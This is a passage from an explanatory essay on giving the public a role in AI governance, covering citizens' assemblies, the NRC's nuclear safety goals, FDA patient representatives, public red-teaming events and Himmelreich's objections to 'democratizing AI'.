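An Irish exercise had a broader sponsor, IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry. Patients had a part in organising it, as did an industry with products to sell. From September to December 2024, a jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and wanted AI always to work alongside humans.

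Governments do not always adopt the proposals of the citizens' assemblies they sponsor. In 2019 and 2020, France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, with 150 members chosen by lottery, proposed measures to cut emissions by at least 40%. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of them and his government weakened others. Visible public participation can be worse than none if officials ignore it, because it lets a government claim public support for a decision it would have made anyway.

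Ireland has connected a citizens' assembly more firmly to political decisions. In 2017, its Citizens' Assembly recommended that the country relax its constitutional restrictions on abortion. The assembly was influential because parliament took up the recommendation and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a similar assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly on AI. Both proposals are still requests to governments.

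### The nuclear safety goals

The closest American precedent for public involvement in setting a numerical risk limit comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, decided to state how safe reactors needed to be. It held two workshops in 1981, published draft safety goals for comment and held four public meetings in 1982, then evaluated the goals for two years before adopting them in 1986.

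The NRC first put the goals in ordinary language. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity. It then translated these aims into numbers:

- The risk that an average person living within a mile of a plant will die promptly in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents.
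- The risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles should be at most 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes.

At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and one-thousandth of that risk is 1 in 2 million a year. A citizen doesn't need to understand reactor physics to have an opinion on whether a plant should be allowed to raise its neighbours' risk of accidental death by a thousandth. Engineers can then work out what the plant needs to meet the limit.

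Public influence was weaker than this sequence suggests. People could comment, but five appointed commissioners chose the 0.1%, and the goals guided the NRC's regulation without themselves becoming licence conditions. Open meetings also attract people with time and a strong interest, whereas a lottery at least invites people who are indifferent. The goals were set for the risk to an average nearby resident, so, like HSE's limits for individuals, they did not directly cap how many people one accident may kill. A commenter might have missed this.

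The process took about five years, which is too slow for a capability threshold that a new model may make obsolete within months. A limit on the danger to people lasts longer. The NRC did not have to reconsider its 0.1% figure whenever engineers designed a better reactor, and an AI regulator could likewise keep its risk limit while specialists updated the tests.

### Patient representatives and people subject to AI decisions

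American drug regulation brings lay people much closer to individual decisions. AIDS activists showed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what patients could contribute, and the agency's Patient Representative Program has since recruited and trained patients to work alongside specialists. These patients advise on how to design trials, what to measure, how to weigh benefits against risks, and what a drug's label should say.

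Patients who advise the FDA contribute both knowledge and value judgments. A patient may know that a treatment causes too much fatigue to hold a job, which a trial that records only survival would not show. The same patient can say whether three more months of life would be worth that fatigue. Others with the disease may disagree, so one representative cannot settle the matter for all patients. The FDA's advisory committees also cannot bind the agency, even when patient members vote.

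Anna Lenhart wants the US government to adapt the programme for people assessed by AI systems, such as applicants for jobs or housing vouchers and defendants seeking bail. *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two pilots. One would place representatives of these people in the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, and the other would place them in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress could add similar programmes to new laws.

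Lenhart points out that a system cannot satisfy all the different measures of fairness at once. One hypothetical example is software that predicts which tenants will stop paying rent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants who will stop paying | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Reliable tenants wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

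The software is equally accurate for both groups when measured by the share of its warnings that are correct. But a reliable tenant in group A is four times as likely to lose a home because of a false warning. A statistician can explain why making both figures equal here would make some other measure unequal, but tenants have a claim to help choose between the measures, and they can explain what a false warning does to them.

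Lenhart warns of "participation washing", in which an agency invites people for show and gives them no real influence. Procurement offers some protection, because an agency can refuse to buy a product if it dislikes what the representatives say about it. An AI programme that recruited through advocacy groups would also have to check who funds them. In 2017 Matthew McCoy and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that at least 83% of 104 large American patient organisations took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies.

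Choosing representatives from the people affected works less well for catastrophic risk. An agency can find people who have applied for housing vouchers, but an engineered pandemic threatens everyone, so a lottery would be a better way to choose representatives for that risk.

### Lippmann, Dewey and public testing of AI

In the 1920s, the American writers Walter Lippmann and John Dewey disagreed about what citizens can do in a society too complicated for any of them to understand. Lippmann, a journalist who had worked on wartime propaganda, thought citizens could not do what democracy required of them, because people cannot follow every public question and those who try are easy to mislead. He wanted specialists to run public affairs and the public to step in, by supporting one side or the other, when those in charge broke the rules.

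The philosopher John Dewey agreed that experts should carry out technical investigations. But he thought they would become an oligarchy if the public could not tell them what it needed. He believed that people affected by a problem could organise themselves into a public, argue about their conflicting interests and judge what the experts' findings meant for them. To do this they would need good information and somewhere to discuss it, which he thought a democracy should provide.

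Applied to AI evaluation, Lippmann's approach would have citizens check whether a company followed its own framework but not get involved in the tests. Dewey's would also have them help decide what counts as a failure. Public red-teaming events have elements of both. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people tested chatbots from leading developers at DEF CON, a computer security conference in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. The companies gained examples of their models failing and still decided which failures to fix.

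A February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, came closer to Dewey's idea. Participants attacked models and also discussed how people would use AI in important parts of Black life, so they could raise problems that no one had written into the test. The DEF CON crowd was much larger but consisted mainly of people who attend a hacking conference.

Lippmann's scepticism is still persuasive for the most dangerous tests. No responsible organiser would ask a randomly chosen group to find out whether a model can guide them through making a pathogen. Dewey's argument is stronger after such a test, when someone has to decide what the results mean for everyone else.

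### A global assembly on the pace of frontier AI

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want citizens to set the pace of frontier AI development. After Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argued that agreement among the chief executives would not be enough. Each company fears that a competitor will keep racing, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

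They compare this to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare. A hunter chases it only after losing confidence in the others. Invented values for one company with one rival make the logic clearer:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
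| Company races | 7 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 7p + 3(1 − p), so slowing down is better when p is above 50%. With four rivals, any one of whom could spoil the agreement, the company would need to be about 84% confident in each, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. This is why Landemore and Tang think the solution is assurance, which requires a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators hired by the companies, using thresholds the companies wrote, could not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as the witness, one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

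The argument depends on racing ahead alone being worth 7. If a company or government thinks it is worth 12, it will race whatever the others do, and a trustworthy witness will not change its mind. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hendrix quotes President Trump, who seemed to see AI this way when he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang could answer that a lead which may end in disaster is worth much less than Trump supposes, but they would first have to persuade him of the danger, and specialists' estimates of it differ by a factor of eight.

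An assembly of a hundred people chosen by lottery cannot tell from a company's records whether the company has kept to an agreed pace, so it would rely on technical inspectors. Secrecy makes this harder, since companies will not want to show their methods to members from rival countries. The assembly could still choose the inspectors, set their questions and hear any complaint that a company had obstructed them. That would be an improvement on evaluators who need the company's invitation, though the inspectors would do most of the verifying.

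Landemore has acknowledged that speed is a problem. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she returns to a plan she had made with Andrew Sorota and Tang. The essay says that, given a few years, the right approach would be deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and ideally local referendums, but that there may not be that much time. An assembly could prepare for emergencies by deciding in advance what should trigger a pause and what evidence should end it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* similarly says that assemblies suit questions about values and acceptable risk, which do not normally require their members to diagnose an urgent technical incident.

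The hardest objection to a global citizens' assembly concerns representation. If 100 seats matched the world's population, India would have about 18, China about 17 and the United States about 4. The US government is unlikely to let such a body slow American companies, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. Giving the United States and China more seats would make them more likely to cooperate but leave everyone else with less say over a risk they share. In 2021, a global assembly on climate change brought together 100 people chosen by lottery. It presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but no government had to follow it.

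The existing alternative works through states. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Diplomats there can make commitments on behalf of their countries, which a citizen chosen by lottery cannot, but a diplomat from an authoritarian state has no mandate from its people. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to this process. It published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue in July 2026. Another option, in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is to let partners run local discussions within a common framework and combine the results. This would be cheaper than flying people to one place and would let participants speak their own languages, but whoever combined the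 results would have considerable power over what was presented as global opinion.

### Giving the public binding powers

Most of these bodies can only advise. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes powers that increase with the risk. Low-risk uses of AI would need only consultation, and medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, stakeholder groups would share formal authority to decide, including veto rights and access to appeals. Safety committees with varied membership could demand changes to a system or order it shut down.

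This would answer the complaint about symbolic consultation, but vetoes have their own problems. The proposal lists seven kinds of expertise, including those of technical practitioners, elected representatives, industry and affected communities. If seven groups each had a veto and each independently objected to 10% of applications, 52% would fail, because the chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁷, or 48%. That failure rate may be appropriate for systems that could kill a million people, but it would be hard to justify for useful software wrongly classed as high-risk. The rules would also have to specify whether a veto can block a safety restriction as well as a deployment, because industry could otherwise use its veto to keep a dangerous system running.

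Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that it is unclear how to identify legitimate representatives of a community and that powerful companies may resist. The committees would not gain enforcement powers until two to four years into a six-year plan. Their first mandatory reviews would cover political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters, so the proposal would need changes to cover biological weapons or loss of control.

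The public could bind a company more directly through its board. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly join or replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Such a board could overrule the chief executive, but its members might have to rely on company staff for information, and it would control only one of the companies competing to develop AI.

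### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks that much of this effort is misdirected. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, first published in 2022, he opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

1. The demand rests on weak grounds, because AI does not in general create a need for legitimacy that wider participation would meet.
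2. It duplicates institutions that already exist, such as legislatures and regulators.
3. Participation takes resources, and the resulting burdens can be unjust.
4. Participants can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to demand it.

The Swiss assembly gives the third objection some support. Forty people spent four days on it, or 160 person-days, so repeating it for 20 major model releases a year would take 3,200. Even for this one assembly, the volunteers were more educated than the people who had only answered the survey. This is a good reason to ask the public for a few lasting decisions, such as a risk limit, rather than a verdict on every model.

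The second objection is sound where the institutions work. If a legislature has debated an acceptable level of risk and given a regulator the power to enforce it, an assembly adds less. But the planned Standards Authority and the White House accord bypassed legislatures, and California's lawmakers let companies decide what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable. Since no elected body has made that decision in these cases, an assembly would not be repeating a legislature's work.

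Himmelreich's first objection is weakest for catastrophic risk. A company need not hold a vote before changing a chatbot's tone, and people can often decline to use the chatbot, but they cannot opt out of exposure to a pandemic. His fourth objection applies to any decision-maker, since executives and specialists also overlook moral problems, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a representative group will be wise.

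Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave AI to the companies. This could mean requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and answer to elected representatives. Supporters of citizens' assemblies could accept much of this and use assemblies to inform the legislature, as Ireland did with abortion. They would have more reason to insist on a separate body when legislators refuse to act, or when a decision affects people in countries that have no vote on it.

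### Which decisions need which people

Under the division of labour suggested earlier, specialists would estimate the risk and the public would set the limit, but several decisions need both groups. The examples below are tests of public participation in general, and only some involved AI.

| Decision | What specialists can contribute | What publics can contribute | Tested example |
|---|---|---|---|
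| Which harms count | What could go wrong and how | Which losses matter, including ones the experts have not studied | Swiss assembly, 2025: citizens chose five issues, with no power to bind the authorities |
| How much risk to accept | Estimates, uncertainty and the cost of each limit | The limit and the margin of safety | NRC safety goals, 1981–86: the public commented and appointed commissioners decided |
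| Which threat models to use | Whether each path to harm is technically plausible | How homes, hospitals and workplaces really operate | No direct example for catastrophic AI risk; Cumbrian farmers identified practical faults in scientists' plans |
| Running the tests | Design, elicitation and interpretation, especially for dangerous abilities | Ordinary uses, unexpected prompts and views on what counts as failure | DEF CON, 2023: volunteers found failures and companies chose what to fix |
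| Whether to proceed | Whether the estimate is within the limit, and whether an emergency requires a halt | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk | FDA patient representatives: they advise and the agency decides |
| Review after an incident | What happened and why | Which questions to ask and who should answer for it | OpenAI, 2026: outside specialists investigated within limits the company set, without a public panel |
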